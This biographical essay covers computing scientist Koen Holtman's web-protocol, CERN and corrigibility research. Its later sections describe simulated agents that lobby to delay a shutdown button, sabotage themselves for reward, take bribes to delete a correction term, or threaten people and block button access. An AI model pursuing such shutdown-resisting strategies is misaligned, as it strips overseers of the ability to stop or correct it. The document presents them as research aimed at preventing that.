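# Koen Holtman: from web protocols and physics computing to AI safety research and European AI standards

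## Education, web protocols, physics computing and industrial research, 1990s to 2019

Koen Holtman is a Dutch computing scientist and systems architect, an engineer who decides how to divide a large technical system into parts and how the parts work together. He helped write web protocols in the 1990s, designed data storage for a particle physics experiment, and spent many years in industrial research. In 2019 he turned to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a hypothetical future AI system that solves general problems at least as competently as a human. More recently he has helped write European standards for AI. His career is of interest mostly because he brought formal methods and the drafting of technical standards, both of which he had practised before finishing his doctorate, to the young field of AI safety. Formal methods use mathematics to specify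 a program or system and to prove that its design has stated properties. A technical standard is a published document, agreed by a committee of experts, that sets out how a product or process must work or how to check it.

### Eindhoven and the hand-in-hand style

According to the one-page curriculum vitae in his doctoral thesis, *Prototyping of CMS Storage Management* (Holtman, 2000), Holtman studied computing science at Eindhoven University of Technology from 1989 to 1995, then took a two-year programme for designers at the university's Stan Ackermans Institute. From 1997 to 2000 he extended his final project from that programme into a doctorate, which he carried out at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics in Geneva. None of this training was in physics, and at CERN he worked for physicists as a computing scientist.

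Holtman described what he learned at Eindhoven in a late 2021 comment thread under *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* (2021), an online essay about research methods in AI safety. He recalled that Eindhoven in the 1990s was one of the places in the Netherlands with the most formal methods. The style he learned there is known by a slogan of the Dutch computing scientist Edsger Dijkstra, "designing proof and program hand in hand". The programmer first writes a mathematical specification of the properties that the finished program must have, then uses it to develop the code and the correctness proof together. The next line of the proof often shows which lines of code to add. Often the programmer needs no theorem prover (software that checks or finds proofs). In harder cases, someone must first develop the mathematical language in which to state the specification.

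Division by repeated subtraction, a textbook case, shows how a proof can dictate code. Given whole numbers a ≥ 0 and b > 0, the task is to find a quotient q and a remainder r such that

a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b.

The programmer splits this goal in two. The part "a = q·b + r and r ≥ 0" becomes the invariant, a statement that must hold before and after every pass through the loop. It is easy to make true at the start: set q to 0 and r to a. The leftover part, r < b, becomes the condition for stopping, so the loop runs as long as r ≥ b. Inside the loop r has to come down, and subtracting b is allowed, since r ≥ b guarantees that r stays at or above zero. But now the equation no longer balances. Only one repair works, adding 1 to q, because (q + 1)·b + (r − b) = q·b + r. The program is then complete:

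```
q := 0;  r := a
while r >= b:
    r := r - b
    q := q + 1
```

The loop must stop, because r drops by at least 1 each time and cannot fall below zero. When it stops, the invariant and the stopping condition together are the specification. For a = 17 and b = 5, the pair (q, r) takes the values (0, 17), (1, 12), (2, 7) and (3, 2). No step required trial and error, and the correctness proof is finished at the same time as the code.

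Holtman contrasted this with the more familiar practice of running a theorem prover over existing code. He thought the hand-in-hand style was especially useful for distributed systems, where several machines or processes run at once and intuition fails quickly. A designer can prove, for instance, that a protocol never reaches a deadlock, in which every process waits for another. The 2021 essay's author, who had done a doctorate in a formal methods laboratory, had found the approach about as intractable as checking afterwards, because it still needs a full specification and, even if it is ten or a hundred times faster than a machine-checked proof, it is still very slow compared with ordinary software development. The distributed algorithms that people prove correct are also tiny, with simpler code than a student's second or third programming project.

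Holtman had made the same complaint about scale in the 1990s. Late in that decade he considered joining academia full-time to work on formal methods, but decided against it. He felt that academics in the field had too little interest in getting beyond toy problems, because a university career seldom rewards work on a problem too large for the page limit of a conference paper. He also felt that industry and its regulators did not want the methods enough to bring them into use outside universities. He recalled this more than twenty years later, but it fits his choice in 1997 to take a doctorate in designing a system for users instead of a conventional research doctorate. He also said that the training often helped him design things and write clearer specifications in his later jobs.

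### Cookies and content negotiation

By then he was already writing standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, publishes its work in a numbered series, the Requests for Comments (RFCs), only some of which are standards. It has no membership cards or dues. Kristol (2001) explained in *HTTP Cookies* that anyone willing to take part constructively may join its mailing lists, and that by custom participants speak for themselves and not for an employer. Holtman, a trainee designer in Eindhoven, could therefore argue on formally equal terms with engineers from Netscape or Bell Labs.

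Holtman's first traceable influence was on privacy. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange pages, does not link one request to the next, so servers recognise returning browsers with cookies, small pieces of data that a browser stores and sends back on the next visit. David Kristol of Bell Labs, who drafted an early proposal for such a mechanism in 1995, added sections on privacy largely in response to Holtman's comments. Cookies can also come from third parties. When a news site shows an advertisement from another company's server, that server can set a cookie even though the reader never chose to visit it. Holtman supplied the wording on what the draft of February 1996 called "unverifiable transactions", in which the user has no chance to review an address before the browser fetches from it, and Kristol used it nearly verbatim. The draft required browsers to refuse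 cookies in such transactions unless the user switched them on, a rule that drew a great deal of hostility to the standard. Kristol credits Holtman with the wording, which does not necessarily mean that Holtman proposed the rule. A September article in the Taipei Times (2001) introduced him as a computer scientist and privacy advocate who had fought to limit what cookies could do.

His largest piece of web work was RFC 2295 of March 1998, written with Andrew Mutz of Hewlett-Packard. It concerns pages that exist in several versions, or variants: the same paper in English and French, say, or as a web page and as a PostScript file for printing. In the older scheme the browser described its abilities and its user's preferences in every request, and the server picked a variant. Holtman and Mutz (1998), in *Transparent Content Negotiation in HTTP*, objected that this scales badly. A full description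 would be very long, and browsers would send it everywhere although few pages have variants at all. They reversed the exchange:

1. The browser requests the paper at its general address, without describing itself at length.
2. The server returns a list of the variants. Each entry gives an address, a quality score from the site's author, and properties such as file type and language.
3. The browser compares the list with what it can display and what its user prefers, and selects one entry.
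4. The browser requests that entry by its own address. To every other machine on the route this looks like an ordinary web request.

This method requires a second round trip, and Holtman and Mutz offered two ways to avoid or shorten it. Intermediate caches can keep copies of the lists and the variants, so that a request need not travel all the way to the original server. Or the browser can send a short description of its preferences and let the server choose, using a selection algorithm that the browser names in its request.

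Holtman and Mutz, in *HTTP Remote Variant Selection Algorithm* (1998), set out that algorithm in a companion document, RFC 2296. The server computes for each variant an overall quality

Q = round5(qs × qt × qc × ql × qf),

where round5 rounds to five decimal places. The factor qs is the site author's own score for the variant. The other four are the browser's scores for its file type (qt), character set (qc), language (ql) and special features (qf), and a factor counts as 1 when the variant or the request has nothing on that point. Suppose a browser rates web pages in HTML at 1.0 and any other file type at 0.8, English at 1.0 and French at 0.5. For a paper in three variants the sums come out as follows, with qc and qf equal to 1 throughout.

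| Variant | qs | qt | ql | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, HTML | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| French, HTML | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| English, PostScript | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The English web page has the highest score, and the server may send it at once because that score is "definite", meaning that every number in it comes from an explicit entry in the browser's request. The PostScript score is only "speculative", since its 0.8 comes from the catch-all entry for other file types. If the site had no English web page, PostScript would have the highest score, 0.80, but the server would have to return the list and let the browser choose. To be sent directly, a version must also score above zero, and as a security measure its address must match that of the general page up to the last slash.

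Because of the demand for definiteness, a browser can shorten the list of abilities it sends by merging two file types into one catch-all entry with the higher of their two scores. Holtman and Mutz state that this is always safe. They do not write out a proof, but one is short. A catch-all score can be too high but never too low. If a speculative variant ranks first, the server does not choose. If a definite variant ranks first, it has beaten the others even though their scores may be too high. A shorter request may therefore require an extra round trip, but it never leads to a worse choice.

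The protocol did not become a standard. Holtman and Mutz (1997) still listed both texts for the standards track in a draft of the companion document, but both came out a year later as Experimental, a label for protocols on trial. In December 2021 the IETF's steering group declared a batch of old web experiments over, found no evidence of widespread use, and reclassified them as Historic (*Document Action*, 2021). The batch included RFC 2296 but not RFC 2295, which remains Experimental.

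The IETF's page *Koen Holtman* lists five RFCs. He wrote one alone, *The Safe Response Header Field* (1998), which was reclassified as Historic in the same batch. The two from 1999 were not made Historic. In one, Holtman, Mutz and Hardie set up the procedure for a central registry of feature tags, the agreed names by which software describes what a device can display. The other, *Media Features for Display, Print, and Fax* (Masinter, Wing and colleagues, 1999), lists Holtman as fourth author and defined a first set of these features, for image size, resolution and colour.

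| RFC | Date | Subject | Status | Later RFCs citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2295 | March 1998 | Content negotiation | Experimental | 13 |
| 2296 | March 1998 | Selection algorithm | Historic | 2 |
| 2310 | April 1998 | Safe header | Historic | 2 |
| 2506 | March 1999 | Registry of feature tags | Best Current Practice | 20 |
| 2534 | March 1999 | Features for display, print and fax | Proposed Standard | 8 |

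Citations are not deployment, but by this measure the shared vocabulary travelled further than the negotiation scheme that first needed it.

### Storing the data of CMS

Holtman's doctorate was a *proefontwerp*, a Dutch designer's PhD in which the candidate designs something that a community of users needs and produces new scientific knowledge as the work requires. He defended his thesis on 29 May 2000. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Paul De Bra and Peter van der Stok as his advisers, and the thesis's title page also names Richard McClatchey as a second supervising professor.

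The users were physicists working on CMS, the Compact Muon Solenoid, an experiment then due to start at CERN in 2005. They expected it to produce one petabyte (a thousand terabytes) of data a year for at least fifteen years. That was about sixty times the size of the largest commercial database in use according to a 1998 survey Holtman cited, which held 16.8 terabytes. The system had to take in new data at 100 megabytes per second while hundreds of physicists read old data at several gigabytes per second. It would also run on hardware that nobody could yet specify. Holtman's subject was the storage manager, the layer of software between the physicists' analysis programs and the largely commercial databases, disks and tape robots underneath.

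Holtman worked by what he called risk-driven, cyclic prototyping. He began each cycle by choosing the most urgent risk that nobody else was already studying closely and turning it into a research question. He ended the cycle once what remained of that risk looked small compared with the other open risks. CMS had a deadline and a long list of risks, so he moved on with partial answers, whereas in pure science, he noted, research on a question ends only when firm evidence supports the answer. The experiment's planners expected to carry architecture and experience from one big cycle to the next, but to discard most of the code.

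Holtman's colleagues in RD45, a CERN project on databases for physics, assumed that analysis would speed up if a program read only the data objects it needed. He ran tests that he expected to confirm this, with a job that read half the objects taking half the time. In general, the job ran no faster. The cause was the hard disks rather than the database, because disks read neighbouring data quickly and gain little by skipping over small gaps. Holtman dropped his planned prototype and turned to clustering, the order in which data lie on disk or tape. Storing objects that a physicist reads together next to each other leaves no gaps to skip. He also turned to reclustering, which changes the order as the physicists' interests change.

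This work produced three sets of results. The first was a set of basic storage policies, which Holtman tested on a large machine with up to 240 programs working at once and a throughput of up to 145 megabytes per second. The second was a working prototype that reclustered data on disk. It could serve about four independent patterns of access before it had to start trading away disk space. He planned to spend his remaining time on rules to minimise that trade, but dropped the plan after concluding that even very good rules would rarely improve performance by a factor of two, his threshold for pursuing any optimisation. The third was a full-scale design for disk and tape together. He tested it only in simulation because CMS had cancelled, in late 1998, the pilot projects for which he was to deliver a working system, so the evidence for this design is weaker than for the other results.

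The project's best-known figure, a sustained 172 megabytes per second written to the chosen commercial database, Objectivity/DB, was well above the 100 that the detector would need. It came from a test with GIOD (Globally Interconnected Object Databases), a project with the California Institute of Technology, which had a Hewlett-Packard Exemplar supercomputer with enough disks and processors for a test at full CMS speed. The GIOD team supplied the raw event data, and Holtman brought his test software, some of his storage policies and his experience in running such trials. Holtman acknowledged that the team had loaded the data into memory beforehand and specified less computation per event than in his earlier tests, from which he had learned more. The purpose was publicity, to let project managers show that they had picked suitable technology. The managers did quote the figure in high-level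 external reviews, and it appeared in at least two American funding proposals.

In the thesis, Holtman validated his designs by measurement and simulation, not by proof. Any help he had from formal methods was the indirect kind he later described. The *K. Holtman* page on the MaRDI portal, an index of mathematical publications, lists further papers from the same line of work and dates them to 2002. They cover monitoring distributed applications, simulation tools, and a large table for finding copies of physics objects.

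### Industrial research

Holtman sums up his professional experience as 20 years of industrial research and development and 10 years of standards creation. In the 2021 comment thread he wrote that after giving up on a career in formal methods he had done "various other things in internet engineering, big science, and industry R&D", but he named no employer or product. The RFCs account for the internet engineering and CERN for the big science, but he describes the longest part of his working life only as industry R&D. His 10 years of standards creation suggest that he did more standards work than the RFCs show, since his part in the IETF documents described here runs only from 1995 to 1999. He also said that his years in industry left him with enough money to spend some of his time on whatever he liked, and in May 2019 he began using that time to work on AGI safety.

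## Why Holtman took up AGI safety in 2019, and how he worked

Holtman began independent research on AI and AGI safety in May 2019, according to his guest biography for *AGI Can Be Safe*, an episode of the Data Skeptic podcast. Before that, he was a systems architect in several industrial R&D organisations, as he states in a short author biography. In late 2021, he explained the change in the comments under *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* by Adam Shimi, a researcher in alignment (making AI systems do what people want). His savings from industry let him work on what he liked and write papers of any length. He had also looked over various "fun" open research problems, and those in AGI safety seemed especially well suited to the formal methods he had learned at Eindhoven.

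Holtman did not list alarm among his reasons, and later in the thread he called the work his "research hobby". He took the danger seriously, arguing that the worst AGI disaster could kill far more people than a plane crash, but he seems to have chosen the field because he thought his tools would work on its problems.

### The debate with Shimi

Shimi had argued that alignment researchers cannot rely on the ordinary methods of science and engineering, because AGI does not exist yet. Nobody can experiment on it or test a solution, and if it is dangerous enough, there may be only one chance to get the solution right. He used "engineering" mostly to mean tinkering, in which people try the best solution they can think of, see how it fails and try again.

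Holtman replied that this left out the more important engineering strategy. Engineers design a modern bridge beforehand, using applied mathematics and materials science, rather than by tinkering. Scientists have to study evolved systems as they are, but engineers build from the ground up and can avoid complexity they couldn't analyse. He thought too much online discussion treated AGI as something that had evolved. He wrote that this may help prove that an alignment problem exists but will not help much in solving it.

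People built bridges for thousands of years before they had materials science, Shimi answered, and the mathematical method needs the science first. For AGI it therefore looked even less feasible than tinkering. This is a good objection, and Holtman never met it head-on. The nearest he came was in his last long comment, where he named two existing mathematical models of superintelligence. One is AIXI, a universal model of an intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The other is the optimal policy of a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward R at each step. The optimal policy π\* is the rule for choosing actions with the highest expected total reward:

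π\* = argmax over π of E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. No agent can collect more of that reward on average, so π\* can stand for a superintelligence even though nobody knows how such a system would learn. A designer can then prove things about an agent that follows π\*. But a real learning system only approximates π\*, and it takes a further argument to carry the proof over.

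Shimi's own first objection to formal methods was that they were slow. Researchers took two years to verify CompCert, a C compiler (a program that translates C source code into machine code), and even then it did not handle the whole language. More automatic techniques existed, but they could not certify a whole compiler. Holtman agreed that checking millions of lines of finished code would not work well. He wanted to use the mathematics for specification and design, where a formally stated invariant can show what a loop is doing more clearly than the code itself. If a useful safety proof took two person-years, he considered the money well spent, given how many lives were at stake. He also repeated a formal-tools vendor's remark that such tools make only the top 10% of programmers more productive.

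Shimi thought writing a specification for alignment was as hard as proving P ≠ NP, a famously hard conjecture in theoretical computer science. Holtman answered that researchers should specify a single useful safety property and build an agent that has it, rather than try to specify all human goals and morality in one step. One such property is that an agent has no incentive to keep people from its off switch. Shimi doubted that anyone could specify even single properties at that level, and asked for examples.

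Holtman replied with an annotated list of thirteen works, three of them his own. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong define a property related to safe switching-off and prove it for some learning systems. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Cohen and colleagues design an agent that is unsure of its goals and can call on a mentor, and prove some bounds on it. Holtman also acknowledged failures. *Corrigibility* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines useful properties but reports a failure to design an agent that has them. No reply from Shimi follows the list.

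Researchers can evidently state some safety properties exactly and prove that model agents have them, which settles the narrow point. Shimi's question was closer to whether any set of such properties adds up to a safe AGI. Holtman replaced that question with an easier one, which is a reasonable way to make progress but leaves the original objection unanswered.

They also disagreed about how complex an AGI would be. Shimi, who had stressed how small the programs designed by proof are, expected it to be the most complex program ever built. Holtman thought that most machine-learning algorithms are very short, and that a few lines of pseudocode can specify everything that goes on in one. He added that most of the millions of lines of code in an airliner run the entertainment system. The safety-critical parts are much smaller and run on separate, isolated systems, which helps to make formal proofs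 about them possible. But the pseudocode describes how a network learns, while the trained network's behaviour depends on numbers that no programmer wrote. Holtman partly conceded this. He reported a broad feeling among machine-learning researchers that mathematical analysis needs a breakthrough before it can contribute much to the safety of deep neural networks. He did not work on that problem, and instead designed mechanisms around the learning component, with proofs meant to hold whatever algorithm is inside.

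This design is also his best answer to Shimi's last objection, that deep learning would produce AGI in 15 to 30 years and formal methods perhaps in a century or two. If the mechanism does not depend on the learning algorithm, it could also be used in an AGI built with deep learning. But a designer would need a distinct reward function or planning step to attach it to, and neither man discussed whether such an AGI would have one.

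Finally, Shimi expected a two-year delay to deter even careful developers, who would fear losing the race to careless ones. Holtman wanted alignment researchers to do those two years of work right away, before anyone had AGI, and to publish designs that developers could add quickly and without deep mathematics. This would address the delay if the designs prove that easy to add, but not Shimi's complaint that most people building AGI do not believe in the danger and so have no reason to add anything. Holtman pointed to the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, which are some evidence about those two companies but not about their competitors.

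### Working alone

Holtman worked from Eindhoven and paid for the research himself. He began by searching for every mathematical paper of interest on corrigibility, the property of an agent that does not resist authorised people who stop it or change its goals. His first paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019), followed in August 2019, three months after he started. It cites his own simulator of AGI agents, which he had put online under an open-source licence. The next paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), also comes with running code, and he published a version of it in the proceedings of AGI-20, an academic conference on AGI.

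Holtman published mainly on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. He announced and explained the papers on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and its more specialised sister site, the Alignment Forum. He published nine posts on the two forums between August 2019 and December 2021. Readers gave the first one 44 points and none of the others more than 22. In 2021 he told a newcomer that independent researchers have to rely day by day on their own judgement of what is good and valuable, and suggested testing that judgement by skimming research agendas and the first pages of papers.

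He kept his distance from the two movements from which many of the forums' readers come, the rationalists, who try to improve human reasoning, and the effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good. Around 1 December 2021 he declined an invitation to join a collective attempt to solve corrigibility, posted as *Solve Corrigibility Week* (2021), and wrote that he did not consider himself "a rationalist or EA". He also criticised the forum because its members had no way to agree that anyone had solved a problem. He observed that companies hold some meetings to explore a question and others to decide it, while this forum could only explore. He had accepted that it was "a community of philosophers", in which people may go on disagreeing because of intuitions that nobody expects them to explain.

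The organiser objected that people can settle such disputes by dropping the contested word and stating which property they mean, and named three lines of work that the community had accepted as progress. Holtman granted that this works in a small, committed group, but replied that the community also included Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the best-known pessimist about AGI, who plainly did not accept any recent work on the site as meaningful progress. Holtman's standard is demanding, since few research communities agree unanimously on anything. He was worried about policy proposals, which need a body of experts who agree that they are coherent and would work, and he did not think the forum could be such a body.

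In 2022 Holtman wrote again that he was not a rationalist. He read academic papers more than the forums, which he visited mainly for links to papers he might have missed and for the occasional long analysis that had taken months of work. He still counted himself part of the community concerned with existential risk from AI.

### Interpretability

In autumn 2022 Holtman applied his view of engineering to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers by studying its internals. He was responding to *Cars and Elephants*, a post of 31 October by the AI researcher David Krueger (2022). Krueger argued that if people can build capable systems from parts they understand, as they build a car, this may be better than trying to make an elephant safe by studying its insides. Holtman agreed. He compared a deep network to a program by an amateur who knows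 nothing of the subject and has adjusted the code until it passes every test. Such a program is hard to interpret and may fail badly on an input that the tests left out. He wrote that software engineers who work on provable safety gave up long ago on proving such "spaghetti code" safe, and that the way to get an interpretable program is to design it to be interpretable. He found interpretability interesting as an intellectual quest but thought it had "very limited potential" as safety engineering for high-risk components.

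Other commenters on Krueger's post gave reasons for doubting this. LawrenceC pointed out that nobody knew how to build a car that could do what GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already did. This is the weak point of Holtman's analogy, because a software engineer who throws away spaghetti code can usually write a replacement. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on model internals at Redwood Research, argued that partial understanding is enough for some purposes. For example, an investigator might detect that a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought people might understand the pieces of a network and still be unable to build such a system by hand. LawrenceC also thought trained networks had turned out easier to interpret than people might have expected, since Redwood researchers had worked out a circuit (a part of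 a network that does one job) in GPT-2-small, a model with 125 million parameters. Another commenter, habryka, thought progress had been slower than hoped.

By 2025 more people shared Holtman's doubts. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that in March Google DeepMind researchers gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, their leading technique, which splits a network's activity into simpler features. A month later Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for more work on interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The article sided with the sceptics, arguing that complex systems do not reduce easily to simple mechanisms.

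### Empty areas and pessimism

Holtman also had a theory of why researchers neglect some promising approaches. In a comment posted after the one on interpretability, he discussed the claim that hardly anyone works on preventing AI systems from colluding because people tacitly believe collusion is inevitable. He doubted this explanation, since it was easy to imagine an AI whose reward function penalizes collusion, and asked why nobody was developing one. He suggested that the reason was loneliness, because most people avoid subjects on which few others work, and those who want citations or replies do better on a subject with more researchers. He offered this as his own model of the community, without data. It partly fits his own situation, because a self-funded researcher can do without citations, though not necessarily without colleagues.

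He was much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, whose published conversations of late 2021 he found "painful to read". In a comment on *Reshaping the AI Industry* (2022), an essay that described alignment research as frustratingly slow, he replied that such extreme pessimism was a minority opinion even on that forum and that he was "quite pleased with the pace of progress". He advised against trying to frighten industry researchers into changing careers, since many of them would accept the milder claim that long-term AI risks need more work. That year, Holtman also responded to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, objecting that many of its supposed truths were speculation about future systems.

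His optimism came largely from his own field. By December 2021 he believed that researchers had solved enough of the purely mathematical problems that interested him that he needed to widen his scope, and he was turning to policy. Those solutions are proofs about models, so they will not much reassure a reader who wants evidence from working AGI systems. Holtman wrote elsewhere that robust safeguards might or might not prove very easy to build, and that either way people should issue warnings and do more research. He even agreed with Yudkowsky that making an AGI unable to manipulate people is much harder than some proposals assume. In his own work he mostly tried to design agents with no motive to manipulate them.

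## The safety papers of 2019 to 2021 and their reception

A corrigible agent does not resist being switched off or given another goal. An agent's utility function can give it a reason to resist, even if the agent has no fear of death and its code never mentions an off switch. The utility function scores outcomes, and the agent picks the actions with the highest expected score. For example, if the score is the number of cars a factory builds, a sufficiently capable agent will try to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, because the factory would then build fewer cars.

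Engineers can put the off switch of a simple machine out of the machine's reach. In his 2019 paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman argued that this approach fails once an agent can build or take over new actuators, the devices through which it acts on the world. He thought any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection could do this.

The 2015 *Corrigibility* paper, by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, reduced the problem to an agent with one shutdown button and two utility functions, a normal one for before the press and a shutdown one for after it. They asked for a combined function with five properties, to which Holtman added the sixth:

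1. The agent has reason to shut down once someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to cause the press.
4. Any sub-agents and successors it builds obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.
6. It has reason to maintain the sensors and actuators that it will need for shutdown.

The 2015 authors found no design with all five and declared the problem wide open. Holtman claimed to have all six.

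### The car factory

Holtman tested his designs in a toy simulation in which an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric ones. People press a button that means "stop making petrol cars" at the end of step 6, unless the agent interferes. A petrol car earns 2 points before the press and loses 2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. The agent can make the press happen earlier or later by building 9 petrol cars in a step instead of 10 and spending the spare resources on lobbying. The number of steps that one round of lobbying moves the press is called lobbying power. Points lose a tenth of their value with each step the agent waits for them.

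At a lobbying power of 0.2, the uncorrected agent builds petrol cars for five steps, lobbies in step 6 and returns to petrol cars in step 7, after which people press the button. One round of lobbying moves the press from 6.0 to 6.2, which delays it by a full step because time runs in whole steps. The agent builds one fewer car while lobbying, which loses it 2 points. In step 7 it earns 20 points from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. Discounted by one step, the extra 10 points are worth 9, so the agent gains 7 points overall. At a lobbying power of 0.6, it lobbies in twelve steps and delays the press until after step 14. At 2.0, people never press the button.

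A designer could remove the incentive by hand, by letting an electric car earn 2 points after the press, so that the press costs the agent nothing. But the balance has to be exact. At 1.5 points the agent still lobbies for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press. The designer would also have to know the right number before switching the agent on. Armstrong's indifference method lets the agent compute the balance itself at the moment of the press, so that it has nothing to gain or lose from the press. Holtman's version of the correction is

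f_c(x) = V(R′_N, x) − V(R_S, x).

Here x is the state of the world at the press. R′_N is the reward function that applies before the press and R_S the one that applies after it. V(R, x) is the total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R would collect from x onwards. The agent receives f_c once, in the first step after the press, on top of what it earns under R_S. Its total is therefore

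V(R_S, x) + V(R′_N, x) − V(R_S, x) = V(R′_N, x),

which is what it would have collected if its goal had never changed. After a press at step 6, 19 steps remain. Petrol cars would be worth about 173 points over those steps and electric cars about 86.5, so the agent receives a one-off 86.5 and has 173 either way. Lobbying now costs a car and gains nothing. In Holtman's simulations the corrected agent builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that, at every lobbying power he tried up to 5.0.

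"Corrigibility" (2015) had studied a similar correction but computed it from the moment before the button press. When Holtman simulated a simplified version, the calculation replayed the agent's last action. If that action was a round of lobbying, its 9 petrol cars counted as 18 points under the old goal and −18 under the new one, which gave the agent an accidental bonus of 36. With enough lobbying power, the agent brought the press forward to collect the bonus sooner.

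### What Holtman proved

Holtman's main proof covers the first and fifth properties. Before the button press, the agent acts exactly like one that has only R′_N, and afterward it acts exactly like one that has only R_S. The proof requires three conditions: at least one of the agent's best actions must always leave its reward function intact, the scores must not depend on which reward function is in the agent's computing core, and the physics of the agent's surroundings must not depend on that either.

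Holtman developed the simulator, the agent model and the proofs together so that each could guide the others. He discovered why the last condition matters when he could not finish the proof without it. If the surroundings can react to the contents of the core, the agent can build a device that sabotages electric car production when it detects R_S there. This lowers V(R_S, x), which the correction subtracts, and so raises the agent's reward. Holtman called this "virtual self-sabotage" and designed an improved correction that needs only a version of the first condition.

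Holtman thought the first condition was unavoidable, and illustrated it with two animals. The Unstoppable Weasel gets into the agent's core and chews the wiring, and no action can keep it out. Holtman conceded that no agent can be corrigible in a universe with such a weasel. The Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its own correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its reward function, it refuses until the Cat offers 5,006 cars. But a high penalty also gives the agent a reason to devote a lot of resources to protecting its core from unlikely dangers such as meteorites.

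The other properties depend more on engineering. An indifferent agent has no reason to touch the button, but a small side benefit is enough to give it one. In one simulation, it leaves the button alone if pressing or disabling it would reduce a step's production by 1%, but does one or the other if that would increase production by 1%. In another, the agent can bet on its car output after building a small arm that presses the button if it loses. Building the arm takes no resources. The agent accepts favourable bets and ignores the arm, which Holtman counted as a failure of the third property. His remedy is to make such actions require substantial resources. For example, the agent might run only while a control centre keeps sending it signed messages, so that disabling the "button" would mean cracking the encryption or attacking the centre.

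The correction also removes the agent's incentive to prepare for what follows a button press. It will not give up even one petrol car to save the equipment it will need to make electric ones. To address this, Holtman added a second term, g_c, to the normal reward function R_N, giving the R′_N in the formula. This term deducts 10,000 points in any step from which an agent with the shutdown goal could no longer earn at least 5. For the fourth property, he relied partly on g_c and partly on an expectation that advanced agents would have an incentive to keep control of whatever they build. As he acknowledged, his claim to all six properties therefore holds only with help from the agent's engineers and its surroundings.

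### The papers of 2020 and 2021

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman replaced the button with an input terminal that lets people change the agent's goal as often as they like. Each change adds a correction of V(old goal) − V(new goal) to the agent's utility, which generalizes the 2019 correction. He proved that the agent always acts as if its present goal will never change, a side effect he called "bureaucratic blindness". In one run, it stops work in step 6 to build extra petrol-car equipment, although its goal changes right afterwards and it never uses the equipment. A worse flaw appeared in a second toy world, where people attack the factory if it goes on making petrol cars for three steps after an update. The correction compensates the agent for the future it would have had by ignoring the update, but it is too small because that imagined future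 now includes the attack. The agent therefore lobbies for delay again at powers from 0.4 to 0.8, though not at the lower and higher values that Holtman tried.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Holtman obtained the same behaviour without a balancing payment. The agent learns a model of the real world, plans in an altered copy of that model, and carries out the chosen action in reality. For a stop button, the copy is altered so that the button does not stop the agent, and no plan gains anything directly by guarding it. For an input terminal, where people can upload a new goal, the copy scores every future step by the present goal, whatever anyone types. An agent that planned in an accurate model could compare making 10 paperclips with uploading a goal worth 10^10000 points, and would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman considered the new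 construction much easier to understand, because a diagram shows what had taken dense proofs in 2020. He also pointed out that it leaves a problem unsolved, because the people in the copy can still affect paperclip production. The agent might therefore plan to threaten them, and a threat works better if the agent first blocks access to the button.

### "Holtman's neglected result"

Early discussion was mostly about whether the layer could be used with machine learning. Holtman announced the first result in the post *New paper* (2019). In the comments, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on trained systems that develop their own goals, objected that developers cannot simply choose an agent's utility function, because training on a corrigible function may produce a system that does not have it. Holtman agreed that the property could be lost, and said he would rather add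 the layer to the finished agent. He did not know whether or how anyone could do this with a neural network, which is a serious limitation now that the leading AI systems are neural networks. The objector added that a trained model might be too opaque to modify, and might already act dangerously during training.

In the same discussion, Holtman distinguished two meanings of corrigibility. In his own papers, it means that an agent does not interfere with a button. Others use the word for an agent that keeps learning what people want and accepts their corrections as part of that learning. He regarded the two as independent safety layers and warned readers not to look for the second in his work.

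By 2023 people on LessWrong were calling the 2019 paper "Holtman's neglected result". Holtman, by then busy with European AI policy, replied that he could not fully blame the world for neglecting a paper full of dense mathematics. He was more upset about the neglect of the two later papers, which present the same results more accessibly.

One reader who worked through the 2019 paper concluded that it did not solve corrigibility. This reader took g_c to be an extra reward for shutting down that the correction term fails to balance, so the agent would gain by pressing its own button. Holtman answered that g_c protects the agent's actuators and has nothing to do with pressing the button, and that an incentive to press would show up in his simulation and would have made his proof impossible. The definitions in the paper support him. The correction term is built from R′_N, which already includes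 g_c as a penalty, so it compensates for g_c and the balance holds. The simulated agent with g_c does not lobby in either direction. The reader also complained that nothing motivates the agent to preserve the button. Holtman could only point to his physical measures, which make tampering difficult.

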